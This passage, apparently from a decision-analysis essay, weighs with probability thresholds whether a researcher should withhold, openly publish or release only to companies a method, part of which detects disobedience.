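| Does a duty of rescue require it? | Nearly, since it takes little effort and helps on every reasonable estimate | A safer option does as well, such as releasing only the part that detects disobedience, if her chance of helping is below 53% |
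| Does extra weight on harm forbid it? | No | The weight is above 3, or above 1.33 if her chance of helping is only 40% |
| Does caution forbid it? | No, even if she goes by the worst figure in her range | The range extends below 33% |
| Does it take account of others with the same choice? | Yes, even if another group that is right 60% of the time has judged the method harmful | That group is right more than 75% of the time |

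The restriction matters most to someone who can't defend a single estimate. She may withhold the method if her only other option is to publish it openly, but not if she can restrict the release, unless she gives extra weight to the harm she might cause.

Her agreement with the companies could fail, and a complete failure would have the same effect as open publication. Restricted release would still be better than withholding at every estimate from 40% to 70%, as long as the agreement has at least a two-thirds chance of holding. Before she hands anything over, she should find out which companies have kept similar promises.
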